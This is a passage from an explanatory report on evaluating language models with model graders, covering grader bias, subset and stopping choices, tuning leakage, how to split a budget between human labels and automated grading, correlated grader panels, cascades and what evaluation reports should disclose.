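An interval doesn't correct for bias, though. Arawjo cites recent papers that validate a grader on a small human-labelled sample, report high agreement, and then run significance tests on the raw scores. Their p-values account only for chance error. Lee and colleagues warn that an apparent gain in such a test may reflect the grader's mistakes instead of a better model. Nobody knows how many of these findings are false. Arawjo asked some of the researchers for their data, but they couldn't share it for ethical reasons.

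**Unstated subset rules** The formulas for chance error assume that the items are a random sample. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data.

Running only part of a benchmark also lets researchers choose the subset. This is harmless if they fix a random subset in advance, but it can produce false claims if they try several. Suppose a developer tests the two equally good models on ten separate random subsets of 100 items and reports only the most favourable result, which looks the same as a result from a single subset. With an unbiased grader, each subset has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant win for the developer's model, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 22%. If the grader favours that model by 3 points, the chance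 of at least one such win rises to about 65%.

Stopping early has a similar effect. If a developer checks the results after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 19%, even without grader bias. Readers can't detect this either if the report gives only the final number of items.

Developers usually improve a grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels and changing the prompt to reduce disagreements. If they then report agreement on the same items, the figure is too high. Arawjo notes that tools for building graders rarely separate the items used for tuning from those used for validation, although machine-learning researchers have long done so when they train models.

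The inflation can be large. Suppose a developer tries 20 grading prompts on 50 labelled outputs, and each prompt truly agrees with people 80% of the time. If the prompts' errors are independent, luck will raise the highest observed agreement to about 90%. With balanced labels, the reported kappa would then be about 0.80 instead of 0.60. Prompts for the same model tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation would usually be smaller.

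Reusing the tuning items can also bias prediction-powered inference. If the developer has adjusted the prompt until the grader does well on the labelled outputs, the estimate of the grader's error from those outputs is too small, and most of the bias stays in the corrected score. Arawjo counts even informal changes as this mistake, such as rewording a prompt after reading a few disagreements.

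## How should a limited evaluation budget be spent?

Most of a small budget should usually go to human labels. With a moderately accurate grader and labels at $5 each, the best split spends about 80% on labels and is worth only 14% more than spending the whole budget on them. A grader saves much more when the outputs already exist or when labels require an expert. Extra graders add little because they tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Passing hard cases from a cheap grader to a stronger one mostly saves money without improving accuracy.

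### The best split between labels and grades

An evaluation that combines a grader with some human labels costs:

budget = T × c_item + n × c_label

Here T is the number of outputs the grader scores, n is the number of those that people also label, c_item is the cost of generating and grading one output, and c_label is the cost of one human label. With these symbols, the formula for the effective number of human labels in section 3 becomes:

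1/n_eff = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/T

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the human labels.

At the best split, an extra dollar brings the same improvement whether it goes to labels or to grading. A dollar buys 1/c_label labels, and each label reduces (1 − ρ²)/n by about (1 − ρ²)/n². The improvement per dollar is therefore (1 − ρ²)/(n² × c_label) for labels and ρ²/(T² × c_item) for grading. Setting these equal gives:

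n/T = √[(1 − ρ²)/ρ² × c_item/c_label]

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the same rule in terms of the grader's average squared error.

Suppose a researcher has $1,000. Generating and grading an output costs 50 cents, and a human label costs $5, the example price in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026). The grader has a ρ² of 0.4, close to that of the section 3 grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The best ratio is √(1.5 × 0.1), or 0.39 labels per graded output. At that ratio, $1,000 would buy about 410 graded outputs and 159 labels.

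| Graded outputs | Human labels | Effective human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 50 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 156 |
| 500 | 150 | 208 |
| 410 | 159 | 211 |
| 300 | 170 | 206 |
| 200 | 180 | 188 |

If generation accounts for 40 of the 50 cents, an output that is labelled but not graded costs $5.40, and the budget covers 185 of them. The grader therefore adds the equivalent of 26 labels, which narrows the 95% margin of error from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points for a score near 50%. The popular design of grading a thousand outputs and labelling a hundred is worse than not using the grader.

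A researcher can check any split by comparing the labels' share of the variance with their share of the budget. The two should be equal (*Causal Judge Evaluation*, 2025), and here both are about 80%. If the labels' share of the variance is larger, the researcher should buy more labels.

The formula requires a value for ρ² before any labels exist. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) recommends a small pilot to estimate the variances and leaves the pilot data out of the final analysis. Angelopoulos and colleagues also test a pilot of 200 labels, but keep those labels in the final estimate. At $5 each, 200 labels would use the whole budget in this example.

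A rough guess of ρ² is good enough. If the researcher assumes 0.4 and the true value is 0.6, the split above is equivalent to 251 labels, compared with 260 for the best split. If the true value is 0.2, the split is equivalent to 181 labels, compared with 186. A value from an earlier test of a similar grader is therefore usually sufficient, and a small budget is better spent on the main test than on a pilot.

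### When does a grader pay for itself?

The next table shows how much the best mixed design improves on labels alone. The percentages don't depend on the size of the budget. The break-even value is the ρ² above which the grader is worth its cost.

| Situation | Generate | Grade | Label | Break-even ρ² | Gain at ρ² = 0.2 | Gain at 0.4 | Gain at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | $0.40 | $0.10 | $5 | 0.18 | 1% | 14% | 40% |
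| Outputs already exist | $0 | $0.10 | $5 | 0.08 | 9% | 34% | 82% |
| Expert labels | $0.40 | $0.10 | $50 | 0.02 | 14% | 44% | 100% |
| Agent tasks | $6 | $1 | $5 | 0.84 | None | None | None |

Generation costs matter because each additional output must be generated before it can be graded. In the agent example, each one takes another $6 run, so having people label every run is cheaper than generating more runs for the model to grade. When labels require expensive experts, however, even a poor grader is worth using.

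The rule from Angelopoulos and colleagues has a lower threshold, c_item/(c_item + c_label), which is 0.09 in the original example. That threshold only determines when people should label every graded output. Dropping the grader also saves 10 cents per output, which raises the break-even value to 0.18.

Arawjo arrives at similar thresholds from simulations that ignore prices. A grader is worthwhile if its ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if its ρ² is below 0.2. For right-or-wrong labels, these values correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. Based on the table, these thresholds seem best treated as defaults, since the right threshold depends heavily on what a label costs.

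*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that comparing two models on the same items depends on a different correlation, between the human score difference and the grader's score difference on each item. A grader can track quality well across easy and hard questions but be bad at picking the better of two answers to the same question. When grading is almost free, the number of labelled items needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is this paired correlation.

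In section 6, detecting a 4-point gap took about 970 items. With a paired ρ² of 0.4 and unlimited grading, people would still have to label both models' outputs on about 580 items, for a total of 1,160 labels at a cost of $5,800. The $1,000 budget is worth about 105 labelled pairs, enough to detect a gap of roughly 12 points with 80% power. To detect a 4-point improvement, a researcher would need a larger budget; otherwise, they would need to choose a different question.

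### Which outputs should people label?

Random sampling is the safest choice because it requires no assumptions about how the grader errs. Arawjo adds that in a paired comparison, people must label the same items for every model. If the models have separate items, each needs its own random sample. Researchers who can't sample at random should disclose this and prefer paired tests, which held up best in Arawjo's simulations when the sampling was imperfect.

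**Balanced between good and bad outputs.** The Rogan-Gladen correction needs estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so the researcher can choose how many good and bad outputs to label. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about 10 of each, then aim for this ratio:

bad/good = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

where p is the grader's raw score. More labels go to the kind of output on which the grader makes more mistakes, and to the kind that is more common in the test.

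For the grader in section 3 and a raw score of 60%, the ratio is 1.15, so 200 labels would cover about 107 bad outputs and 93 good ones. This lowers the 95% margin only slightly, from 10.3 points to 10.2. For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, the margin falls from 9.7 points to 8.4, but 200 random labels without a grader would give a margin of about 4 points.

The ratio is also hard to reach, because nobody knows which outputs are bad before people label them. Finding 50 bad outputs from this model would take about 500 labels. Choosing outputs by the grader's verdict would distort the measured sensitivity and specificity unless the researcher reweighted the results. The rule is therefore most useful for picking from an existing pool of labelled outputs, and it depends on the grader having the same error rates on the new test as on that pool.

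Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the confidence interval to under 10 points. The estimated true score in that example is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. At a true score of 50%, the same grader would need about 640 labels to get an interval that narrow.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give an output a higher chance of being labelled by people when the grader is less certain about it. Ideally, this chance is proportional to the grader's typical error on outputs of that kind, and people label all of the most uncertain ones. The estimate stays unbiased because every output has some chance of being labelled and the method divides each correction by that chance. For example, the correction from an output with a 20% chance counts five times.

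The gain depends on whether the grader's confidence predicts its mistakes. On two of the datasets that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested, this method did only slightly better than random labelling. A version given perfect information about the grader's errors did much better on several datasets, so the weak point is the confidence estimate.

**By algorithm.** Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, choose outputs for a different purpose, estimating how well a grader agrees with people:

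1. The grader and several other models score every output.
2. The algorithm measures how well the grader agrees with those other models on the full set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one where this agreement is closest to its value on the full set.
4. People label that subset, and the researcher calculates the grader's agreement with them.

Across 15 datasets, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer labels. On a medical dataset, it saved $1,041.67. The method assumes that a subset that represents the grader's agreement with other models also represents its agreement with people. This assumption is doubtful for outputs where all the models make the same mistake.

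Unell and colleagues accept some bias in their estimate to reduce its total error. The estimate can help a researcher decide whether to adopt a grader, but it doesn't measure the evaluated model. Researchers also shouldn't reuse the chosen labels in a later correction as if they were a random sample.

### Are several graders better than one?

Ten graders who agree provide much less evidence if they make the same mistakes than if their errors are independent. If the errors of k graders have an average correlation of r, the panel provides as much evidence as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent graders.

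*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between nine graders, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight graders were worth 3.51 independent ones on one benchmark and 2.89 on another.

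If ten graders each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, the ten votes on each pair form a cluster, like the repeated answers in section 6. Researchers should therefore average the votes on each pair and count 100 observations instead of 1,000.

The effective number of graders isn't the number of human labels they replace. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes the diversity of a panel's errors from the savings in human labels. To find the savings, we can return to the $1,000 example and suppose that each extra grader also costs 10 cents per output and has the same accuracy:

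| Panel | Correlation of errors | ρ² of the average score | Effective human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grader | – | 0.40 | 211 |
| 3 graders | 0.39 | 0.53 | 218 |
| 9 graders | 0.39 | 0.59 | 188 |
| 3 graders | 0 | 0.67 | 257 |

Using three graders with realistic errors is slightly better than using one, but using nine is worse because their fees leave less money for labels.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for graders that make different errors from one another. They compared three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer, without an explanation. Jev is the commercial grader that picked between two answers in section 5. All five graded 5,003 pairs of an output and a rubric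 criterion, from nine datasets with human ratings.

Despite the different design, the mistakes overlapped heavily. On Jev's most confident wrong answers, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since the human raters had disagreed with one another on most of Jev's. But the language models also repeated wrong answers on items where all the raters agreed.

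Rao and Callison-Burch found that a panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader. This comparison is demanding because they identified the best grader using the same human ratings they used to measure its accuracy. A researcher without such ratings doesn't know which grader is best, and using a panel at least avoids relying on the worst one alone.

Rao and Callison-Burch cite 2024 work by Verga and colleagues, who found that panels of smaller graders from different companies can reduce bias. That is a good reason to use two or three graders when one of them is related to an evaluated model. A panel doesn't replace human labels, because it can still be wrong: the six-grader panel in section 8 reported a false difference between essay topics.

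Paying for repeated verdicts from one grader has a narrower use, because it reduces random variation in the grades but not the grader's bias. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives more calls to the items on which the grader's scores vary most. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to graders with different prices, since a small specialised grader may be more reliable than an expensive general one in some fields.

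### Cheap graders with a stronger fallback

A cheaper grader is often a better use of the budget than a larger panel. In the $1,000 example, a free grader with a ρ² of 0.35 would be as useful as the 10-cent grader with a ρ² of 0.40. A grader that cost $1 per output would need a ρ² of about 0.73 to match either of these, and about 0.6 to match labels alone.

Rao and Callison-Burch found cheap graders that were nearly as good as expensive ones. Jev graded all nine datasets for about 6 cents, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. In 27 accuracy comparisons, Jev was significantly better four times and significantly worse four times. The Decider was better eight times and worse five times. Many of the remaining comparisons were too imprecise to show that the graders were equally good.

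A cascade can save money by keeping a cheap grader's high-confidence verdicts and sending the rest to a stronger grader. With Jev as the cheap grader, the cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine datasets. It cost about 7% as much as that model on RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers, but saved practically nothing on the student essays in ELLIPSE.

The gains in accuracy were small. With fallbacks from the same inexpensive class, no cascade beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold using the test answers. More expensive fallbacks didn't change this much. A cascade improves on its fallback only when it keeps a correct verdict from the cheap grader that the fallback would have got wrong, which is rare if both graders make the same mistakes. On ELLIPSE, Jev was also about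 as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Rao and Callison-Burch cite more favourable work on cascades. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) uses human labels to set the confidence threshold so that the cascade reaches a guaranteed rate of agreement with people. This makes a cascade safer to use, but the labels add to its cost.

Researchers can also use the stronger grader to correct the cheap one's average, just as they can use human labels to correct a grader. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 with a small Gemma model as the cheap grader and the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash in place of the human label. Reaching a typical error of 5 points cost about 40% as much as using Gemini on every item. They had set the method's parameters using comparisons between other models, and they saved less when they had to start with a pilot.

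*Causal Judge Evaluation* combined GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, and had GPT-5 score 5% of the items. This ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 throughout. The most precise split would have had GPT-5 score about 17% of the items. At those prices, evaluating a single system would be only about nine times cheaper, so the published saving probably comes from spreading the GPT-5 scores over several systems. Sharing a correction between models is risky when the grader treats them differently (see section 3).

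Mistakes that both graders make don't harm this kind of correction, because it estimates the stronger grader's average score. But the corrected score has the same bias as the stronger grader, so a claim about what people would think of the outputs still requires human labels.

### Minimum labels and separate tuning data

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or other condition, and the accompanying software won't report corrected results with fewer than 15. These minimums keep the statistical methods reliable, but the results can still be imprecise. With 30 labels, 300 graded outputs and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective number of labels is 47, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

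Thirty labels are also too few to show whether the grader is good enough to use. If the measured ρ² is 0.4, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.65, which covers both a useless grader and a very good one. With 159 labels, the interval narrows to about 0.28 to 0.51.

Labels for tuning the grader's prompt must be separate from those that correct its scores (see section 8). Arawjo suggests setting them aside at random before anyone looks at the data, or collecting them in a pilot. If the grader is poor, the researcher can use the human labels alone or improve the grader and check it on new outputs.

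Tuning a grader can cost more than the grader saves. If the researcher in the example spends $250 on 50 tuning labels, the remaining $750 buys the equivalent of 158 labels, fewer than the 185 that $1,000 would have bought without a grader. The tuning would pay for itself only if the grader were used in about $2,100 worth of evaluations. A small project should therefore use an existing grader and prompt, or no grader at all.

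### What a report should state

Official guidance covers disclosure more than sample sizes. According to Arawjo, a NIST draft calls for evaluators to report confidence intervals, while Canadian guidance calls for them to reduce model graders' errors. Arawjo notes that such guidance often leaves evaluators to choose the method.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on 8 July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks for enough information that readers can understand a result and use it responsibly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the document as a case for maximum transparency. The same series includes advice from Singapore on combining rule-based checks, model graders and people.

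Arawjo's checklist is more specific about graders. Adding the details that readers need to judge a subset gives this list:

- **Items:** the size of the full test set, how many items ran, how the researchers chose them, and whether they fixed that number in advance.
- **Models:** the exact versions, prompts and settings of the evaluated model, the grader and any reviser, and the number of runs.
- **Human labels:** who the raters were, how many outputs they labelled for each model, how the researchers picked those outputs, and how often the raters agreed.
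- **Tuning:** which data the researchers used to develop the grader, and confirmation that none of it reappears in the correction.
- **Grader accuracy:** ρ² for each model, with the full table of verdicts where the labels are categories.
- **Result:** the raw and corrected scores, the correction method, the confidence interval and the effective number of human labels.
- **Comparisons:** the paired difference between models, and how many models, prompts and subsets the researchers tried.
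- **Cost:** separate totals for generation, grading and labels.
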